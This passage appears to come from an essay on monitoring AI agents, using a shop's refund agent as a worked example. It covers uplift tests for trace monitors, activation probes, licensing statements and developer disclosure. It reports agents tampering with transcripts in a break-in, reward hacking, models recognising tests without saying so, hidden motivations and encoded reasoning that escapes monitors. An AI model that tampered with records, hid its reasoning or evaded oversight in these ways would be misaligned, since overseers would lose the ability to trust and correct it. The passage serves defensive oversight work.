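- the trace as it arrived, labelled as raw, summarised or encrypted, or a note that none came
- the tool call, the order record at that moment, and the payment result
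- each check's verdict and version, and what it received
- any decision by a member of staff.

The agent must not have write access to any of these records, or it could tamper with them, as agents did with some of the Hugging Face transcripts.

Storing traces creates a privacy risk because an agent may copy a customer's address into its reasoning. If the shop stores traces separately from calls and verdicts, it can restrict access to the traces and delete them sooner.

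### Measuring uplift first

Before the shop pays for a monitor to read traces, it should measure how much the traces help. The test should use past refunds that the shop knows were proper or improper, and all the improper ones should be refunds that the action checks let through. A refund on a 41-day-old order wouldn't help with this measurement, because the action checks catch it without a trace.

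Suppose the shop finds 40 improper refunds of this kind and 400 proper ones. Its monitor catches 20 of the 40 improper refunds without trace summaries and 32 with them. It passes 380 of the 400 proper refunds either way, so the uplift is 0.285.

That number is hard to act on until the shop converts it into refunds. If 20 of its 2,000 refunds a month are improper and get past the action checks, the summaries would help the monitor catch 16 of them instead of 10, and staff would review 115 flagged refunds instead of 109. Catching six more improper refunds is worth six more reviews, unless the refunds are tiny or the monitor is expensive.

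A small test can easily mislead. With only ten improper refunds, a rise from five caught to eight might mean that the summary helped in four cases and hurt in one. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 37.5% of the time. If the summary helped in 15 of the 40 cases and hurt in 3, the probability of a split at least that uneven by chance would be below 1%.

*Early work on monitorability evaluations* (Kinniment, Nix and colleagues, 2026) suggests using measurements of monitor performance to decide how much monitoring an agent needs, and what kind. In April, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets from their monitorability tests, with code for the g-mean² score, and the shop can reuse some of this material. The shop would still need its own refunds as test cases, and it would have to repeat the test whenever the model, the monitor or the provider's summaries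 change.

If the uplift is low, the shop might do better to change the agent than the monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that a smaller model reasoning at greater length can match a larger one at low effort and be easier to monitor. This setup takes more compute in total.

### One refund agent, check by check

An agent that handles refunds for damaged goods shows how the rules fit together. The shop allows refunds within 30 days, requires a photo, and pays only to the original card.

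| Check | What it receives | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt check | The customer's message | Attempts to manipulate the agent |
| Refund tool | An order number and an amount | Nothing, but it can pay only the original card |
| Action check | The call, the order record and the customer's refund history | Refunds that are late, too large or repeated |
| Trace monitor | The call and order record, first without the trace summary and then with it | Claims that the agent doubted but paid anyway |
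| Output check | The answer and the payment result | Promises that don't match the payment |

The trace and the action can disagree in several ways:

| Trace summary | Tool call and order record | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The order is 12 days old, so a refund is due | The order is 41 days old | Block |
| The order is late, but the policy's purpose allows an exception | The order is 41 days old | Block, and let staff consider an exception |
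| The photo shows no damage, but the customer mentioned a lawyer | $60, within every rule | Hold |
| Only the $40 shade is broken | $140 for the whole lamp, within every rule | Hold |
| None | $60, within every rule | Pay, and record "not assessed" |
| None | $140, within every rule | Hold |
| The photo shows a broken lamp | $60, within every rule | Pay |

The order record is enough to decide the first two cases, so nobody has to work out why the agent wrote what it did. With the $40 shade, the agent may have made a mistake in the tool call, or the summary may be wrong. The guardrail can't tell which, but the disagreement is a good reason for a person to look at the photo before the shop loses $100.

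The last refund goes through because the action check allowed it, and the clean summary adds no support. The refund may still be improper, because every check would pass if the photo was unconvincing and the mention of a lawyer swayed the decision, but the agent recorded neither. To find such cases, staff could review one in 50 of the refunds that no check flagged, or about 40 a month. With four improper refunds left among roughly 1,900 each month, they would have only an 8% chance of finding one in a given month and a 64% chance over a year. Resubmitting old requests without the mention of a lawyer would be a quicker way to detect that particular influence.

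### Internal-state monitors as a second source

An agent's activations may contain evidence of things it never writes in its trace. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and activation probes that detect it in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result. A probe takes little compute to run, but it tests only for the property its developers trained it to find.

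Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a more open-ended tool that turns activations into text. It uses two modified copies of the model. One receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$. The other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation, giving $\hat{h}$:

$$h \rightarrow z \rightarrow \hat{h}$$

Training rewards the pair when $\hat{h}$ is close to $h$. A description that leaves out something important should make the activation harder to rebuild.

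The tool finds things that traces omit. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the tool's descriptions contained signs that Claude had recognised the test in 16% of cases, though its written reasoning never mentioned this. The rate was below 1% in real conversations, so the tool wasn't reporting these signs indiscriminately. Anthropic also trained a small model to have a hidden motivation and set an automated auditor to find it. The tool raised the auditor's success rate from less than 3% to between 12% and 15%, so the auditor still failed in most cases.

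The descriptions can also be false. One referred to the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text the model was reading. Anyone can catch that error by checking the text, but a false claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to check. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes instead of relying on single claims, and tries to confirm them by other methods. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, though they found that descriptions became more informative during training. In principle, a private code could be used to rebuild the activation just as well as plain English.

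In December, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* why Anthropic is putting more effort into this. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that read text may catch less. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence. In May, Anthropic had called its tool impractical for reading every token of a long transcript, because each activation takes hundreds of tokens to describe. The production monitors presumably read selected points or use a method that needs less compute.

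A guardrail should therefore treat an internal-state monitor as it treats a trace monitor, and let it call for a review but not clear anything. How much it adds depends on whether it catches different cases. If two monitors catch shares $D_1$ and $D_2$ of the harmful sessions and their misses are independent, together they catch

$$1 - (1 - D_1)(1 - D_2)$$

If a trace monitor catches 36% of harmful sessions and a probe independently catches 50%, the two together would catch 68%. If the probe already catches everything the trace monitor does, the total stays at 50%. Using both could also raise the false alarm rate to nearly 2% if each wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions.

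Nobody has shown how well such tools would work in a serious incident. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) searched the reports by METR and OpenAI on the Hugging Face break-in and found no mention of activations or interpretability, and METR couldn't query the main model involved. The shop has even less access and depends on its provider to run these monitors. If it ran an open model itself, it could train its own probes or start from the code and trained tools that Anthropic has released for several open models.

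### A licensing statement for the refund agent

An organization that follows all these rules can still overstate what its monitoring has established. Li and colleagues propose attaching a short "licensing statement" to every claim about oversight, to spell out which conclusions the evidence permits.

The statement specifies the property someone is claiming, the tier of access, and the material they examined. It then goes through the links between the model, the trace, the output and the monitor, and marks each one that the claim needs as supported by a test, unsupported by a test, or assumed. "Unsupported" can mean that the test was inconclusive. For an assumed link, the statement should explain how someone could test it. The verdict follows mechanically:

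- A conclusion is licensed if tests support every link it needs.
- It is conditionally licensed if at least one link is assumed and none is unsupported.
- It is not licensed if any link it needs is unsupported.

For the shop, using the invented test above, a statement might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Aim | Find improper refunds that pass the action check |
| Property | Monitorability of improper refunds |
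| Scope | One model version, with 440 old refunds for damaged goods, 40 of them improper |
| Material | Trace summaries (Tier III), tool calls and order records |
| Comparison | The same monitor without the summaries |
| Model → summary | Tested, unsupported. A sentence about a lawyer consistently changed 12 of 200 decisions, and no summary mentioned it |
| Raw trace → summary | Assumed. The provider could test it by comparing the two |
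| Summary and call → monitor | Tested, supported. The monitor caught 32 of 40 and passed 380 of 400, against 20 and 380 without summaries |
| Licensed | Flagging similar refunds for staff to review |
| Conditionally licensed | Telling an auditor that the agent wrote down a doubt because the summary reports one |
| Not licensed | Telling a customer that the summary gives the reason for a decision |

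The system also shouldn't pay a refund just because the monitor found nothing, since the monitor missed a fifth of the improper refunds in the test.

The format is useful because it ties each conclusion to a specific test, so a manager can see that good monitoring results don't justify quoting the summary to customers. But it can license a use on too little evidence. In Li and colleagues' example of the AI tutor, the link to the monitor counts as supported because the monitor beat a 50% baseline, even though a rule that looked only at the answers did equally well. Their full version of the statement notes this, but the licence is the same. A shop that copied the shorter version could license its monitor without learning whether the traces helped, so the comparison without traces should be compulsory. The shop also still has to decide how many errors are acceptable, because the label "licensed"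 doesn't specify this.

### Five things developers could disclose

Davies and Bearman describe trace monitoring as a chain of five conditions and propose what developers should disclose about each. The shop can check some of these conditions itself, but for those it can't test, it depends on what developers publish. When several measures get worse at once, the earliest broken condition in the chain is where monitoring first failed.

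| Condition | Indicator | Audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| The trace exists, and the model needs it for complex reasoning | Access to raw traces for qualified outsiders, with details of the architecture that they can check | Partial for all three |
| People can read it | Average legibility, from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow) | Partial for all three |
| It reflects the model's computation | Scores on tests for post-hoc justification, internalized reasoning and encoded reasoning, before and after the later stages of training | Partial for all three |
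| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviours that get past it | Partial for all three |
| The trace adds to what actions reveal | Monitor performance with actions only, the trace only, and everything | Full for all three |

Davies and Bearman chose these from 21 candidates, scoring each from 1 to 5 on how informative, measurable, verifiable, easy to collect and acceptable to developers it would be. They acknowledge that the middle of the scale is a matter of judgment and that nobody scored the candidates independently.

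The audit covers public documents up to mid-October 2026. Davies and Bearman are encouraged that every indicator has been reported by at least one developer, but only one of the five, uplift, has been reported in full. Uplift is also the hardest for outsiders to verify, scoring 2 out of 5 for verifiability, the lowest of the indicators they selected. The three developers use different tasks and measures, so a customer can't compare their figures.

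Some of that is a deliberate trade-off. Davies and Bearman don't prescribe particular tests, partly because developers might train their models to do well on them. But letting developers choose their own tests makes it hard to compare them. Disclosure also doesn't stop monitorability from declining. OpenAI reported that Astra was less monitorable and released it anyway.

For a deployer, Davies and Bearman's biggest omission is coverage, meaning whether a monitor reads all the relevant traffic. That was the gap before the Hugging Face break-in. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) lists coverage first among six claims that independent evaluators working inside a developer should test. The next two are that the monitors would detect an agent operating outside the developer's control and that the monitors themselves are trustworthy. Apollo Research has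 announced a first pilot of such evaluations with OpenAI. This would also answer Davies and Bearman's call for someone to repeat their audit with deeper access.

### Objections to wider access

Developers have good reasons to keep raw traces from the public. Competitors could train their own models on them, and traces sometimes contain dangerous information that the answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman accept both points and recommend access only for qualified outsiders, such as governments, accredited researchers and embedded evaluators. Several developers set a precedent in early 2026 when they gave METR raw traces from internal models for a pilot risk assessment.

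Architecture is more sensitive, and Anthropic has warned of a high risk that details about it would leak by accident. Redwood Research suggests that outsiders could verify a developer's claims without seeing the design, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements. This would be weaker evidence than an inspection because it depends on informed employees being willing to speak up. But it is still much better than an unchecked claim, and it answers most of the secrecy objection.

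Privacy is a harder problem. Customers who send the shop a photo of a broken lamp haven't agreed to let researchers read an agent's reasoning about them. Reading activations could be even more intrusive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their tool brings out traits the model can infer from context, such as a user's gender or occupation. Evaluators can avoid most of this by measuring legibility, faithfulness and uplift on test prompts, but they need real traffic to learn how well a monitor works in practice. Anthropic's figure for real conversations came only from users who had opted in to training. That protects other users, but people who opt in may not be typical.

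The cost depends on who is paying. Davies and Bearman expect disclosure to be fairly cheap for developers, who already publish system cards and run many of the tests. Reading everything in deployment costs more, but Anthropic's self-assessment reduces the expense because the model has already processed the conversation and needs only a short instruction and a few tokens of output. The shop can't reuse the provider's work like this. It pays for the summaries, for a monitor to read them and for staff to follow up, so it should know its own uplift before it signs up for all three.
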